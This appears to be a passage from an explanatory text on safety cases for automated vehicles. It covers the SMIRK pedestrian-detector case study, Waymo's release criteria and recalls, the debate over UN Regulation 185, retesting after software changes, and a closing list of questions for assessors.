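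Results that count against a claim also belong in the safety case, and AMLAS provides a log of erroneous behaviour for them. SMIRK's log covers people at the edge of the picture, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at short range. It omits the road worker and the two collisions in the system tests. In the deployment argument, the log supports the claim that predicted errors will not violate the requirements, so nobody has to justify that claim for an error missing from the log. A useful entry would include the affected requirement, the model version and the person responsible for resolving the error.

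Borg and colleagues report that the companies in the project were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The team therefore removed most of the details of who contributed what, and acknowledges that this weakens the work. Changes to the documents can still be traced, but an assessor who doubts a judgement may not find out who made it.

### How Waymo decides on a release

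Nobody had to decide whether to put SMIRK on the road. Waymo has to make this decision repeatedly for its driverless taxis. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company uses:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | whether the hazard analyses and the resulting safety measures are complete |
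| Cybersecurity | how easily an attack could succeed, and with what consequences |
| Verification and validation | which requirements have not passed their tests, and the risk this leaves |
| Collision avoidance testing | outcomes of conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | collisions per million miles by severity, compared with human drivers |
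| Impeded progress | improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | how often the car breaks or obeys a rule |
| Vulnerable road users | behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | performance in scenarios likely to cause injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | the worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
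| Risk management | gaps between intended and expected behaviour |
| Field safety | new risks that appear in service |

The descriptions of four criteria mention simulation as a source: predicted collision risk, rules of the road, severity estimates and risk management. Its role is clearest in the predicted collision rate, which combines real collisions and near misses with *counterfactual* simulations. These calculate what would have happened under different conditions, for example if a test driver had not taken over. This lets the company predict the new software's collision rate from a few real events. It later compares its predictions with what happens on the road.

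The owner of each method writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior managers and engineers reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation and later approves the release. No criterion has formal priority over the others, although a single event has blocked a release in the past. Favarò and colleagues think such different risks cannot currently be added up into one number, so the final judgement is qualitative.

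The Board also decides how to release. It can exclude dense fog, start with part of the fleet, or limit the total mileage and how it is divided between cities. Suppose that tests can only rule out rates above one serious collision per million miles (an invented figure). With a cap of 200,000 miles, the company can expect at most 0.2 such collisions before it looks at the data again. The cap limits the total harm if the release is a mistake, but it can't replace a limit on collisions per mile, because it doesn't reduce the risk to a pedestrian who steps in front of one of the cars.

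Waymo does not publish the targets in this paper, and one criterion has the placeholder ">X%" instead of a number. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they cite other publications for how the company sets some of its targets. An outsider can learn from the paper which questions Waymo asks and who answers them, but can't check whether a given release should have passed. By contrast, anyone can recalculate SMIRK's miss rates, but nobody had to take responsibility for a release.

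Waymo tries to guard against bias by having people who don't run the methods write its safety case, partly because outsiders to a method are more likely to find reasons to doubt it. Another reviewer then checks their work. But all of them work for Waymo, so an external assessor would still add independence.

### Rules without fixed pass marks

External review is central to the new UN rules on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that either a type-approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the manufacturer's safety case, depending on the country.

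The rules rely on audits, a safety case and in-service monitoring. Auditors examine the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the processes and responsibilities by which it finds and deals with risks. The safety case is the argument that a particular system is safe enough to release, and in-service monitoring then checks whether that argument was right. The general standard is that the system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", and no fixed list of tests settles whether it does.

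Supporters of this approach point out that automated vehicles differ too much for one set of tests. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle authorities, welcomed the draft because it sets out what a system must achieve without prescribing sensors or algorithms. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, values combining a safety case with a safety management system, because software changes after approval and documents written once would soon be out of date. Manufacturers can also tune their cars to a fixed test. A safety case has to cover road workers, for example, if they are in the ODD, whether or not a regulator thought of testing for them.

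Critics object that nobody can measure the standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members build most of the cars sold in the United States, supported adopting the rules but complained that the draft doesn't define a careful driver or how to prove that a system is equivalent to one. It also said the draft has no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers testing without end. It added that rules about a company's processes do not guarantee a minimum level of safety. Consumer Reports agrees that the comparison with a human driver is not enough without objective criteria.

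Consumer Reports and the Alliance disagree about the remedy. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to examine safety cases, which could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA also asks for independent review, as well as public summaries and regular updates. The Alliance doubts that outside reviewers have the technical capacity to assess a system in every complex situation, and says their review would also be subjective. It prefers measurable, scenario-based criteria that manufacturers can certify themselves.

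Governments have begun to fill the gap in different ways. China told a UN working party that its national rules would build on the global text but contain more detailed provisions, according to UNECE. Under the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), proposed in May, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard. They could define the behaviour expected of the system or compare the system with a model driver. Two manufacturers could then meet the same standard by different measures, one of which may be easier to satisfy.

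The critics are right that numbers are missing, but fixed tests alone would not supply them, because a handful of passed runs can't show a low failure rate. It would be better to require the numbers in the safety case. The manufacturer would give the assessor its acceptance criteria, and show how it derived them, before running the final tests. The authority could add a few tests of its own as a minimum for every car. This would still depend on assessors who know enough to reject a bad derivation, so the Alliance's doubt about their capacity should be taken seriously.

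### What to test again after a change

A safety case applies to one version of the system in one ODD. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* says the company repeats its review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. The UN rules help to keep versions distinct because they do not let a system rely on learning that modifies it while it drives, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

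After retraining a detector, the team can usually keep the hazard analysis and the acceptance criteria, but it has to repeat the tests of the model, each slice and the complete system. In SMIRK, it would also have to retest the safety cage, even if the cage was unchanged, because a detector that draws slightly larger boxes would give the cage different images and could change which people the cage rejects.

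Simulation makes this repetition practical. The 83 hours of simulated encounters in the risk-budget example would take 50 minutes on 100 computers running in real time. The team should draw new encounters for each version, just as it needs new images after a repair.

A larger ODD means revisiting more of the safety argument. If SMIRK had to drive at dusk, the team would need a new hazard analysis, new images, new estimates of how often dangerous encounters happen, and evidence that the simulator is realistic in low light. A larger ODD can also undermine the reasons for design decisions. For example, Borg and colleagues justify the cage's permanent rejections on the grounds that only one object appears in each scenario, which would no longer be true if the ODD included scenarios with two pedestrians.

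A software change can also make an old, unchanged feature dangerous. Waymo's cars have features that stop them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 the company finished a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

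- Mid-September: Waymo deploys the release widely.
- 22 September: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it. This is the first known case.
- October: engineers investigate why such events have become more frequent and find the cause.
- 30 October: the Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent correction.
- 5 to 17 November: the correction reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages.
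- 2 December: the Safety Board decides on a formal recall.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall report doesn't describe the tests before the release, so it is unclear why they didn't reveal the problem. But a test of the prediction software alone might well have shown an improvement. Engineers would have had to run the complete system through a long stop behind or opposite a school bus to catch this failure, and to treat every feature that uses the predictions as changed.

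The correction did not end the problem. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), though some of those cars may not have had the new software yet. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), mentions no crash. A test written only to reproduce the August defect would not have caught this failure. The hazard was the same but the cause was a person's mistake, so the claim "the car remains stopped for school buses" also needs evidence about the remote assistants.

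Road data can also reveal a condition that the safety case handled badly from the start. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a possibly impassable flood on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, the company excluded times and places with a high risk of such floods from the cars' ODD. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final correction when it filed the report in May. Restricting the ODD first was sensible because it takes effect at once. But the restriction requires evidence that the company can predict where roads will flood. Before lifting it, engineers would have to add floods of different depths to the tests, check that the simulated sensors respond to water as the real ones do, and look for related conditions, such as ice or mud, that might expose the same weakness.

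### Questions for an assessor

- Which ways of hitting a pedestrian do the requirements leave out?
- Which acceptance criterion does each threshold come from, and did the team fix it before seeing the results?
- Which hazard does each safeguard make worse?
- Who or what in the ODD is missing from the test data, or appears in it only once?
- How many independent trials does each result represent?
- In which conditions has anyone compared the simulator with reality, and how many of the tests fall outside them?
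- Which results count against the claims, and where has the team recorded them?
- Who could have stopped the release, and did anyone outside the company review the decision?
- What has changed since the tests, and which of them has the team repeated?
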